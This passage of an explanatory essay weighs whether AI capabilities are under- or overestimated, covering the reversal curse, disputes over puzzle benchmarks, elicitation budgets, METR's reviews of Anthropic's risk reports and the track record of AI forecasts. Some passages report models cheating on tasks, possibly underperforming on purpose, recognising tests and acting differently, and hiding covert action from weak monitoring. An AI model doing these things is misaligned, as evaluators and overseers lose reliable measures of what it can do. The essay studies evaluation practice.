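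This is probably because people write "Tom Cruise's mother is Mary Lee Pfeiffer" far more often than the reverse. Training a model on that sentence makes it more likely to produce the mother's name after the son's, but not necessarily the son's name after the mother's.

The researchers could not inspect GPT-4's training data, so they also trained GPT-3 on invented facts, such as that Uriah Hawthorne composed *Abyssal Melodies*. When the training sentences put the description first, the model could supply the name from the description 96.7% of the time, but it could almost never supply the description from the name. Larger models and extra paraphrases did not help. Yet models could easily reverse a fact that was in the prompt, so an examiner who tested them only that way would have missed the problem.

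More recent models do much better with widely known facts. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. To make sure that a fact was in a model's weights, they looked only at facts the model could complete when shown the original passage. When GPT-5 had to answer at once, it got 82.9% of questions right in the original direction and 74% in reverse. When it could reason first, the gap shrank from 9 points to 2. None of the 13 models did worse on reversed questions when the test was multiple-choice, so the models could recognise the reversed fact even when they could not produce it.

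The reversal curse has not entirely gone away. *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute* (2026) tested models on facts they had learned in only one direction, and found that reversing them was still hard even when the models could reason first. Reasoning helped mainly by letting a model propose answers and check each one in the direction it had learned. GPT-5 may have done better on facts from Wikipedia because those facts often appear elsewhere in both orders. A company that trains a model on its own documents may therefore run into the curse more often than someone who asks about film stars.

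### Failures that did not last

The main reply to this case is that many failures once cited as proof of a limit disappeared within a year or two. The cipher tests are an example. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) repeated some of the first paper's tests a year later on OpenAI's o1. Earlier models had done far worse on rare versions of tasks than on common ones, but o1 did about equally well on both. For instance, it correctly formed acronyms from the second letters of words 99.9% of the time, compared with 100% for first letters.

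However, the pattern remained. On the cipher, o1's accuracy still fell from 92% for the most likely messages to 47% for the least likely. On easier word lists, o1 had sorted so well in both alphabetical and reverse alphabetical order that no difference could show. When McCoy and colleagues made the task harder by using only words that began with "i", o1 did better at alphabetical order, which is more common.

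Defenders of AI may be right that the failures keep shrinking, even if sceptics are also right that new ones keep turning up in the same kinds of places. Success on a famous failure is poor evidence of progress, because once people have discussed it online, the right answer may enter the training data. Writing new and unusual tasks each year, and measuring whether the performance gap between familiar and unfamiliar versions is closing, would be more informative. In the tests on o1, that gap had narrowed considerably in a year.

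Broad claims about limits have fared worse than specific ones. Mitchell quotes a 2022 essay in which Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, and the philosopher Jacob Browning wrote that a system trained on language alone would never approximate human intelligence, however long it was trained. Later systems do not test this claim directly, because their builders also used images and reinforcement learning. But anyone who took it as a reason to expect little from language models would have been surprised when their successors solved open problems in mathematics. Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder, said more cautiously in late 2025 that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". This could be true even if models do very well on tasks that resemble their training.

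### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

In June 2025 Shojaee and colleagues argued in a widely discussed paper that reasoning models had a basic limit. They tested the models on puzzles whose difficulty they could raise step by step. In the Tower of Hanoi, the solver moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves. In River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents cross in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless the actor's own agent is there too.

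The models, which included o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, did well on small puzzles but got worse as the puzzles grew, until they solved almost none. As they approached that point, they wrote less reasoning, although they had plenty of room for more. They did no better when the prompt contained a method for solving the puzzle.

Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, objected that several of these failures came from how the tests were set up. River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs with a boat that holds three, so the models scored zero for failing to solve impossible puzzles. A Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks takes 32,767 moves, and at about ten tokens per move, the full list would be around five times the 64,000 tokens the models could write. When Lawsen asked instead for a short program that would print the moves, several models usually wrote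 a correct one, though he ran only a small number of trials.

Anthropic's Claude Opus wrote most of this reply, and Lawsen later called it a joke full of errors, according to the news site The Decoder. But the point about the boat was correct, and *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) also found that the original tests included unsolvable puzzles.

Shojaee and colleagues revised their paper to remove the River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs and the Tower of Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks, but kept their main conclusion. The models had begun to fail at Tower of Hanoi with seven or eight disks, where the answer fits easily within the length limit, and at River Crossing puzzles with only three pairs, which take 11 moves. Lawsen had conceded that the failures began well below the limit, and suggested that models were choosing to stop early.

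All-or-nothing scoring could produce some of the collapse, as it does with long sums. Suppose a model gets each move right 99% of the time:

| Disks | Moves needed | Chance of a perfect solution |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | 93% |
| 5 | 31 | 73% |
| 7 | 127 | 28% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% |

A small, steady error rate would therefore look like a sudden loss of ability, but it does not explain all the results. Claude 3.7 Sonnet almost always solved the five-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes 31 moves, while its first mistake with eight disks typically came at around move 40. A model with a steady error rate that slipped that early would fail the five-disk puzzle about half the time. A steady error rate also does not explain why the same model could make around 100 correct moves in the Tower of Hanoi but only about four in River Crossing. Shojaee and colleagues suspect the reason is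 that larger River Crossing puzzles are rare on the web, which is similar to how McCoy and colleagues would explain it.

The two sides also disagreed about whether a model should be allowed to write a program. The Apple researchers compared this to using software in an exam on doing integrals by hand, where the student may get the right answer but the teacher learns nothing about the student's understanding. Lawrence Chan, an AI researcher quoted in The Decoder, asked why anyone should judge a model without its tools when products such as ChatGPT include them. If capability means what a system can do when someone uses it well, Chan is right about the Tower of Hanoi, since a short program solves it at any size. The Apple test is more relevant to problems with no known method to program, where a model has to keep track of many steps itself.

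## The view that AI systems look less capable than they are

In the dispute over the Tower of Hanoi, models that could not write out a very long list of moves could write a short program that printed it. Anyone who had seen only the failed lists would have underestimated the models. Some researchers think tests often lead to this mistake. They treat a test result as a lower bound, meaning the system can do at least this much and a better test might show more.

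### What a failure shows

A success shows that a model can do a task, once the tester has ruled out luck, memorised answers and cheating. A failure is weaker evidence that it can't, because a better prompt or another tool might have changed the result. The marking program may also have rejected a correct solution, as it did for many problems in SWE-bench Verified.

Failures are still evidence, and a simple calculation shows how much. Suppose a tester thinks there is a 50% chance that a model can do a task if someone finds the right approach. Suppose also that if the model can do it, any one approach has a 30% chance of showing this. After one failure, the chance that the model has the skill is:

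(0.5 × 0.7) / (0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5) ≈ 41%

After five different approaches have failed, the chance that the system can do the task is 14%, and after ten it is about 3%. A single success would have raised it to 100%. These figures assume that the approaches are independent. Ten prompts that all forbid a calculator count as closer to one approach than ten, because they could all fail for the same reason.

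A tester who allows only one attempt may also miss a skill that a model shows occasionally. A model that solves a problem 5% of the time will usually fail a single attempt, but it has a 92% chance of solving the problem at least once in 50. The extra attempts help only someone who can recognise a successful one. An attacker can run 50 exploits and see which one works, but a patient with 50 different diagnoses from a chatbot has no similar way to find the right one.

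### Gains from prompts and tools

In *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, Kojima (2022) added the words "Let's think step by step" before each answer from an OpenAI model. Without any change to the model's weights, its score on MultiArith, a set of arithmetic problems that take several steps, rose from 17.7% to 78.7%. Its score on the harder school math problems in GSM8K rose from 10.4% to 40.7%.

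The exact wording mattered too. *Large Language Models Are Human-Level Prompt Engineers* (2022) reports that the same model scored only 57.5% on MultiArith when prompted with "Let's think" alone. A program that searched for better instructions found a longer one, which told the model to work step by step to be sure of the right answer and raised its score to 82.0%. A tester who asked the questions plainly would have underestimated the model by at least 64 points, and one who used Kojima's phrase by at least 3, and neither could have known this from their own result.

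That trick matters less now because builders train models to reason before they answer. But giving a model time to reason can still change its results, as it did when GPT-5 had to recall facts in reverse.

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, looked for a way to compare such gains. They sorted the techniques into five types:

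- tool use, such as training a model to use a web browser
- prompting methods, such as Kojima's
- scaffolding, which is software that calls the model repeatedly and organises its work
- solution selection, in which the model produces several answers and a program picks one
- data generation, which produces new examples for further training

A five-point gain on one benchmark may be harder to achieve than a ten-point gain on another, so the researchers converted each gain into a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain. This is the factor by which the computing power used in training would have to increase to produce the same improvement. For example, suppose a model's score rises by 10 points whenever training uses ten times as much computing power, and giving the model a web browser raises it by 7 points. The browser's compute-equivalent gain is then 10^(7/10), or about five.

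Most of the techniques surveyed were worth more than a fivefold increase, and some were worth more than twentyfold. They were also cheap. Further training typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training, or under $1 million for a model that cost $100 million to train.

These figures describe techniques that worked. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own, and researchers are more likely to publish a method that helps than one that does nothing. A technique can also help a lot with one task and not at all with another, so multiplying the factors together would not give a reliable estimate of a model's hidden potential.

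Because the cost is low, many different people could improve a model after its release, as Davidson and colleagues point out. A thorough pre-release test in January cannot include a technique that somebody invents in June, so the result may be too low by summer even though the model has not changed.

### Tests that are too easy

A tester who wants to set an upper limit on what a model can do needs tasks that the model fails even with good elicitation, and these are becoming hard to find. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to quickly set an upper limit for Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 by giving it 38 of METR's hardest software tasks. The model solved some that every public model METR had previously evaluated had failed. METR could not set a limit, and wrote that it would need to develop more hard tasks to do so by testing alone.

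Mythos 5 sometimes misread subtle instructions, and in an open-ended research task it chose poor ways to measure success. METR judged that it probably could not fully and reliably automate advanced research projects lasting several weeks. But METR based this judgement partly on past trends and a little information from Anthropic, and thought it would need more time, more tests and more help from the company to be more confident.

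Anthropic had run into the same difficulty a few months earlier, when it argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research. Its models already did so well on most of its tests of independent work that it learned little from them, so it relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its staff. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which covers the February 2026 version, concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported its claim. Staff who use a model every day may understand it better than anyone could from a benchmark, but it is hard for an outsider to check their opinions.

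### Models the public cannot use

Most people judge AI by the models they can use, but the leading builders have stronger ones. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), an Axios article, drew on more than two dozen people familiar with the debates inside the two companies. They said that the unreleased models were far more powerful than the public ones, and that many employees no longer believed the models could be released safely.

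Some of the evidence is public. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a problem more than 150 years old, and an unreleased OpenAI model helped produce hundreds of other proofs. Mills also reports that internal models had not yet surpassed people in virtually every field.

The size of the gap is uncertain. Mills's sources are anonymous, and "far more powerful" is imprecise. Anthropic described a smaller gap in August 2026. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), the company's staff used an internal model heavily for coding and other work, and noticed an improvement on many tasks. Anthropic had no plans to release the model, but considered it a smaller advance than the one from Opus 4.6 to Mythos. The gap probably varies a lot, since it narrows whenever a company releases its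 best model.

Even a short delay matters when progress is fast. Ho and colleagues estimated that the length of the tasks the best models could complete was growing about 7.6-fold a year. At that rate, people who see new models six months late are judging AI by systems that can complete tasks only a little over a third as long as the newest models can.

A company may also release a model but restrict some of its capabilities. In September 2026, OpenAI said it would release its Astra model widely but at first limit its strongest cybersecurity capabilities to trusted testers (Axios, *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs*, 2026). An ordinary user who got poor results from Astra on a security task would learn little about what it could do.

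Outside evaluators can see more than the public, but they cannot always publish what they find. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so readers have to take much of the assessment on trust. Anthropic's reason was that the details could help other AI developers.

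### Present failures and future systems

In *What AI can currently do is not the story*, Erdil (2025) argues that AI's current failures are a poor guide to what it will be able to do more than a few years ahead, though critics often judge it by them. Erdil, who used to work at Epoch AI, accepts that past trends are often the better guide for tasks AI can already do to some extent, but there is no trend to extend for tasks it cannot do at all.

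Erdil's main evidence is historical. In an influential 2013 economics paper, Frey and Osborne reasoned that computers could do only what programmers could specify in rules. Neural networks then learned many tasks that nobody had written rules for. Later in the decade, some economists described AI as a cheap way to make predictions. That description fit the systems of the time but not the text and image generators that followed. A 2016 table of what AI could and could not do, by the AI researcher Andrew Ng, did not mention programming, mathematics, image generation or answering questions.

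Erdil finds the same mistake in a 2024 estimate by the economist Daron Acemoglu that AI would raise economic output by about 0.7% over ten years. Roughly, Acemoglu took the 20% of work that language models could affect and assumed that automating 23% of it would be worthwhile, which gives 4.6% of all work. Costs on those tasks would fall by about 15%, a productivity gain of 17.6%. Applied to 4.6% of work, that gain raises output by about 0.8%. Erdil considers this reasonable for slightly better language models, but the calculation leaves out tasks that AI cannot yet do.

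Erdil would start from the human brain instead, since it proves that a physical system can do these tasks. The brain performs perhaps 10¹⁵ operations a second, and a person lives about a billion seconds by the age of 30, so a sufficiently good learning method should need no more than 10²⁴ operations of training. Builders passed that amount around 2023. Erdil thinks they also have enough data for most tasks, and so lack only a learning method as good as the brain's.

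To estimate when they might find one, Erdil assumes that the search will take between 10³⁰ operations, which is about the most that could have been used so far, and 10⁴⁵, a physical limit on how much useful computation evolution could have done. Erdil treats each of the 15 tenfold steps in that range as equally likely to be the one that succeeds. If total computing power grows a thousandfold by 2030, it will cover three of those steps, which gives a 20% chance of success by then. Erdil halves this to allow for errors in this approach, then argues that the true figure should be well above 10%, because more computing power can make up for a worse learning method.

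The number depends heavily on those assumptions, so it would be unwise to rely on it. But the approach has had some success. Erdil expected AI to take over scientific reasoning earlier than a well-known study of jobs had suggested, because people are much less efficient at reasoning of this kind than at seeing and moving. The mathematical proofs of 2026 fit that expectation.

None of this shows that present systems are more capable than their scores indicate. A critic who says that a model cannot run a research project may be right about that model and wrong only in expecting the next one to fail too. People easily confuse the claim about the current model with the prediction about the next, particularly when arguing about whether AI is overrated.

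Expert users may also misjudge progress because, as a system improves, they give it harder work and stop noticing what it does well. The remaining mistakes then take up more of their attention. A programmer who spends the day correcting an AI agent's odd design choices may forget that the agent could not have written the program two years earlier. This is a plausible guess about psychology rather than a measured effect, and the same programmer may also know better than anyone where the agent still fails.

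### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Underestimating a model becomes a practical problem when a company argues that the model is too weak to be dangerous. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, assessed the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models, which pursue aims their builders did not intend. It covered the models Anthropic had in July, including unreleased ones, and concluded that the risk was low. Part of its argument was that the models were unlikely to be good at doing harmful things unnoticed.

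In October, three METR researchers published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose.

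The conclusion therefore depends on an upper limit to what the models can do, and tests support that kind of claim least well. Anthropic acknowledged in the report that its models might be better at covert action than it believed, and that relevant capabilities might change suddenly with scale. Models can also recognise some tests and may behave differently in them.

The review was fairly light. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, although it removed nothing and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published later, in November, had much better access. It drew on extensive private data about a different danger, that AI might greatly speed up AI research. METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe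 from the July models had been low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

Both reviews suggest that Anthropic was probably right about the danger in July but had less room for error than its report implied. Any safety that comes from limited capabilities is also temporary, because Anthropic is trying to make its models more capable.

### How to test claims of hidden ability

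The weakness of the lower-bound argument is that someone can use it after any failure. If a model fails twenty versions of a task, even with good tools and plenty of computing time, a defender can reply that a twenty-first version would have worked. If no result could count against the claim, it provides no information about the model.

Evaluators also need to limit how much they help a model. If a prompt lists every move of a Tower of Hanoi puzzle, any model that can copy will give a correct solution, but the person who wrote the prompt has solved the puzzle.

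The claim that a model cannot do something becomes testable when testers state their elicitation budget. This includes how many people worked on the test and for how long, which tools and prompts they tried, how much computing time the model had, and whether they trained it further. Instead of "the model cannot do this", they report that "we could not get the model to do this with two engineers, one month and $50,000 of computing time". If someone else succeeds with the same resources, that shows the testers missed something. A success that takes a hundred times as much still reveals something new about the model, but it doesn't prove the testers were careless.

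METR already publishes part of this information. METR (2026) states that it had ten business days of access for its September 2026 assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1, could see the model's reasoning, and ran a small number of its own tests. It relied mainly on background trends and on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. Readers can therefore see that the search was short and that much of the evidence came from the model's developer.

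Evaluators can also look for signs that a result is misleading. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) describes using AI to review the written reasoning of OpenAI's GPT-5, which helped METR conclude that the model was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose. The review also found many cases of cheating, which can make a model look more capable than it is. OpenAI's answers to a checklist made METR more confident in the results.

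Later checks would show how often testers miss a model's abilities. Suppose an evaluator lists 100 tasks that a model could not do within a stated budget. A year later, someone could count how many of those tasks other people had got the same model to do at a similar cost. If the count was two, readers could largely trust the evaluator's next list, but if it was thirty, they should treat that list as little more than a first attempt. People who believe a model has hidden abilities could make their claims checkable too, by naming a task, a budget and a date before anyone runs the test.

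## Whether expert forecasts of AI err in one direction

Contests and surveys have recorded forecasts of AI progress since at least 2016, and many of these forecasts can now be checked. If experts simply find AI hard to predict, some of their forecasts should be too high and others too low. Most should be too low if AI tends to be more capable than it looks, and too high if it tends to be less capable.

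Many of these forecasters assigned probabilities to a range of possible results. The median of such a forecast is the value the forecaster thinks the result is equally likely to fall above or below, so an unbiased forecaster's medians should be too low about half the time.

### Benchmark scores from 2021 to 2025

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, an AI researcher at Berkeley, ran a contest on Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accurate forecasts. Forecasters predicted the best AI scores on four benchmarks at the end of June in each of the next four years. One benchmark was MATH, a set of problems from competitions for strong high-school students. The best AI score at the time was 6.9%, while computer science students who tried a sample of the problems scored between 40% and 90%.

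The forecasters expected a score of 12.7% on MATH by June 2022, but the result was 50.3%, as Steinhardt (2022) reports in *AI forecasting one year in*. On MMLU they expected 57.1%, and the result was 68%. Both results were far outside the range they had thought likely. Progress was also somewhat faster than they expected on a video benchmark, but slower on the fourth benchmark, which tests whether networks can still recognise images altered to mislead them.

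The miss on MATH depended partly on luck. Almost the whole gain came from one model, Minerva, whose paper came out within about a day of the deadline. The previous published record was about 7%, so if the paper had appeared a week later, the same forecast would have been too high.

Hypermind's website also limited how wide a range forecasters could enter. But Steinhardt had paid Samotsvety, a separate group with a good record, for a forecast without that limit. Samotsvety gave only about a 25% chance that the score would be above 50% even in 2026.

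Some forecasters learned quickly. In July 2022 Steinhardt published forecasts for June 2023. The MATH result fell at the 41st percentile of his forecast and the MMLU result at the 66th, so he was slightly too high on MATH and slightly too low on MMLU. *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023) finds that the crowd on the forecasting site Metaculus did about as well, but that Hypermind's forecasters were again far too low on MMLU.

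The Forecasting Research Institute ran a larger contest in 2022, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Its 169 participants were specialists in subjects such as AI and nuclear war, and "superforecasters", people with a strong record of predicting events of many kinds. The institute has scored the first 38 of the 172 questions in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* These are the probabilities that the participants gave to what AI went on to achieve:

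| Result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The participants did not underestimate technology in general. They overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would be removing from the air in 2024. The superforecasters' median forecast was 0.32 million tonnes a year and the experts' was 0.60 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million.

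Surveys of AI researchers give a more mixed picture. Katja Grace of AI Impacts asked researchers in 2016 and again in 2022 when AI would reach various milestones. Ajeya Cotra's 2023 post on the blog Planned Obsolescence, *Language models surprised us*, compared their answers with what happened. The 2016 forecasts were reasonably good overall, but AI improved more slowly than researchers expected at games and robotics, and faster at language and programming. For example, they expected AI to be able to write standard sorting programs in Python around 2026, but it could do so in 2021. In the 2022 survey, researchers thought AI was years away from writing a high-school history essay, but ChatGPT came out a few months later.

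### Mathematics in 2025 and 2026

The largest recent errors are in mathematics. FrontierMath is Epoch AI's collection of very hard problems whose answers a program can check. Its hardest part, Tier 4, began in July 2025 with 50 research problems that could each take an expert weeks. The best model on launch day solved three of the 48 problems that Epoch AI kept private, or 6.25%, according to *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath Tier 4 by December 31st 2025?*, a page on the prediction market Manifold. Traders there put a 50% chance on a best score between 10% and 20% by the end of the year. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5 Pro then solved six problems, or 13%.

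In 2026, scores on FrontierMath Tier 4 rose much faster than traders on the prediction market Manifold expected. At one point, traders in *What will be the best FrontierMath Tier 4 score by Dec 31, 2026?* gave only a 4% chance of a score of 90% or more by the end of the year, and considered 60% to 80% the most likely range. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%. It also solved the last problem that no AI had solved before, as henry (2026) reports in *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4*.

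The early and late scores come from slightly different tests. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* describes a revised set of 43 problems, down from 50. Removing seven problems could explain only a small part of the rise of about 90 points.

Even people who expected fast progress were too cautious. Benjamin Todd, who had argued in March 2025 that human-level AI might arrive by 2030, scored his own forecasts and other people's in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). In August 2025 he had predicted that the best FrontierMath score would be 32% at the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. The best score was already 40% at the end of 2025, and 94% by September 2026.

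Forecasts about unsolved problems did worse still. In a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 AI researchers estimated when AI would solve an open problem like those on the Millennium Prize list, seven famous questions that each carry a million-dollar award. Their median answer was about 2054. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute put a similar question to its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which it surveys regularly. The median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve one of the seven, or substantially help to, by 2040 (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*). Spread evenly over 15 years, that is about 4% a year. Todd gave a 7% chance that it would happen by the end of 2027.

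Todd points to an AI solution that OpenAI published in September 2026 for one of the seven problems, on the equations of fluid flow. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) describes a machine-verified proof of another, the Riemann hypothesis, that followed in November.

### Forecasts that were too high

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would be better at the work within five years. Hospitals needed radiologists in 2021 and still do. The forecast combined a claim about reading scans with advice about a whole profession. Even if AI had read scans better than any doctor by 2021, the advice would have been wrong unless hospitals had also bought the software and found another way to do the rest of a radiologist's job.

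Self-driving cars have produced a longer series of failed forecasts. In April 2019, for instance, Elon Musk said that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road the next year, but it had none. Keenable's *AI predictions that missed their deadlines* (2026) collects 29 failed predictions since 1950, 12 of them made between 2016 and 2025. The recent ones are mostly about cars, jobs, AI agents and artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loose term for AI that can do most of what people can do with their minds.

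Several predictions of wide automation had deadlines in 2025. Musk had said that AI would probably be smarter than any single human by then. In March, Amodei said that AI would be writing 90% of code in three to six months. One commentator wrote that an agent called Manus would replace half of all white-collar jobs after six more months of improvement. Taylor, in *2025 in AI predictions*, marks the last two as false and Musk's as mostly false. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five famous predictions by September 2026, and four had failed, including Hinton's. The fifth, that AI would win Olympiad gold by 2025, came true, though the superforecasters had given it a 2.3% chance.

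These lists show that prominent people have often been wrong, but not how often forecasters in general are too optimistic. Keenable lists only failures. Taylor points out that people who expect a lot from AI are more likely to make striking predictions about the next year. Someone who expected little to happen in 2025 probably didn't post about it.

A forecast that misses its deadline can also be closer to the truth than a cautious one. In 2024 Aidan McLau, another of the people on Taylor's list, gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's reasoning models would solve a Millennium problem in 2025. Taylor rightly marks this as false, but less than a year after the deadline, AI had helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, about 28 years before the median date in the researchers' survey. Similarly, Todd thinks that someone who took AI company heads' predictions for the next six months and allowed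 six to 18 months instead would have done pretty well.

### Benchmarks and use in the world

The forecasts above that were too low were about benchmarks and came mostly from contests and surveys, while those that were too high were about what AI would do in the world and came mostly from prominent individuals. The direction of the error could therefore depend on who made the forecast rather than on its subject.

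A better test is to ask the same people both kinds of question, as the newsletter AI Digest did in a survey about 2025. The 421 respondents were mostly early in their careers and expected very capable AI soon. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares their median forecasts with the results:

| Question for the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: machine-learning research problems (human experts = 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
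| SWE-bench Verified: programming | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench: security competitions | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld: simple computer tasks | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath: Tiers 1 to 3 | 40% | 40.7% |
| Yearly revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, at the latest rate | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's most important problem | 2% | about 0.6% |

The respondents did fairly well on the benchmarks, with one forecast clearly too high and two too low. They overestimated public concern, but their worst error about the companies' success was to underestimate revenue. The survey had given them an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion, when the correct one was about $6.4 billion. Many expected revenue to double or triple in a year, so even with the correct figure they would have forecast at most about $19 billion.

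Later figures were also higher than forecast. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic together to be earning $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, and Todd notes that they passed $100 billion in July. *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of extremely rapid progress, had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. Forecasters also expected people to be using AI for about 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, but the figure was 5.7%. Most of them correctly expected no large effect on employment or economic output by now. Todd's own revenue forecast for the end of 2026, $225 billion, may prove too high.

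Expert forecasts of AI have erred in both directions. Forecasters have underestimated how quickly people would pay for AI and use it at work. Their overestimates are mostly claims that AI would soon replace whole occupations or drive cars everywhere.

Cotra's forecasts for 2026 suggest that forecast errors also depend on the kind of task. In January she chose some tasks that she thought AI had about an 80% chance of completing by December, and others that she gave about a 20% chance. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) scores these forecasts in August. AI was well ahead of them in mathematics, where several systems had a perfect score at that year's Olympiad, and roughly on track in logistics. She could not tell whether AI could yet organise a child's birthday party, which she had given 80%, and it was still far from organising a wedding for 100 guests, which she had given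 20%.

### Wording, choice of benchmarks and incentives

The low benchmark forecasts are less independent than they look. If the four results had been unrelated, the superforecasters' probabilities in the 2022 tournament would have implied about a 3 in 100,000 chance of all four happening. But results on MATH, MMLU, QuALITY and the Olympiad all depend on better language models. If one cause would produce all four, the chance could have been as high as 2.3%, the probability of the least likely result. The four misses would then amount to one large surprise, which even a good forecaster has from time to time.

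The arithmetic of percentages also makes some errors look larger. A forecast of 12.7% can be too high by at most 12.7 points, but too low by as many as 87.3. Scores also tend to follow an S-shaped curve, like the one behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, and rise slowly at first. The score on MATH rose more than seven times as many points as the contest's forecasters expected, but about four times as far as they expected when measured as movement along such a curve. Todd thinks he failed to appreciate that a rise from 2% to 4% can represent as much progress as one from 10% to 20%.

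The way people choose benchmarks also tends to make forecasts too low. A new benchmark is useful only if current models do badly on it, so forecasters start from a low score. It also needs answers that are easy to check, and builders can train their models on tasks with such answers. Cotra concedes that she picked her milestones partly because they were easy to specify, which also makes them easier for AI. In the 2021 contest, AI fell short of forecasts only on the image benchmark, which tested robustness instead of knowledge or problem-solving.

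Small differences in the rules can change the result. The MATH score that counted for the contest in June 2023 was 69.6%. By August, a version of GPT-4 that could run code had reached 84.3%, but the contest did not allow calculators. Wording can also mislead readers of a survey. The forum post *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey of AI experts* makes this criticism of one of LEAP's reported results.

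Forecasters' incentives differ. A company head who predicts rapid progress may attract investors and staff, and will lose little if it comes a year late. Superforecasters earned their reputations on questions where the safest answer is often that little will change. Expecting little change works well in most subjects but badly in a field that is speeding up. In the 2022 tournament, individual participants did no better than a rule that assumed no change or one that extended the current trend.

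Accuracy also depends on how much effort forecasters make. Steinhardt had thought AI researchers were worse at forecasting than the contest's forecasters, but he was judging them by hallway remarks. When AI researchers gave formal forecasts with a small reward for accuracy, they did better than the superforecasters.

The timing of the errors fits the idea that forecasters go wrong when the pace of progress changes. Forecasters were far too low in mid-2022, some were close in 2023, the AI Digest group was close on most benchmarks in 2025, and nearly everyone was too low again in 2026. Todd says that in early 2025 he could not tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would continue, so he often chose a forecast between that trend and the earlier, slower one. Forecasters who extend a trend will be too low whenever it steepens and would be too high if it flattened. AI capabilities have not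 had a long flat period since these contests began, so nobody has seen flattening make forecasts too high on a large scale.

### Overconfidence in both directions

Forecasters whose ranges are too narrow can be badly wrong without erring consistently in one direction. In late 2024 Nicholas Carlini, a security researcher, asked readers of his website 30 questions about AI in 2027 and 2030. For many questions, readers had to give a range they were 90% sure would contain the answer. He describes the responses in *Forecasting AI 2025 update* (Carlini, 2025).

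One question was what share of the human participants the best AI system would beat in a programming contest. The readers' ranges were so narrow and so far apart that no answer could fall inside more than half of them. If the readers had been calibrated, about 90% of the ranges would have contained the correct answer. Carlini could therefore show, two years before anyone knew the answer, that many of them were overconfident. He found the same problem across the survey, both among people who expected mass unemployment and among people who thought AI was a fad.

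Some readers also had out-of-date views of AI. They were sure the best AI would finish in the bottom half of contestants, although Carlini thinks OpenAI's o1 could probably have beaten half the field already. Readers of one researcher's website are not a sample of experts, but the finding does affect how to read the 2021 contest. Its forecasters could have kept their median of 12.7% on MATH and avoided most of the embarrassment by giving a 10% chance to a score above 50%.

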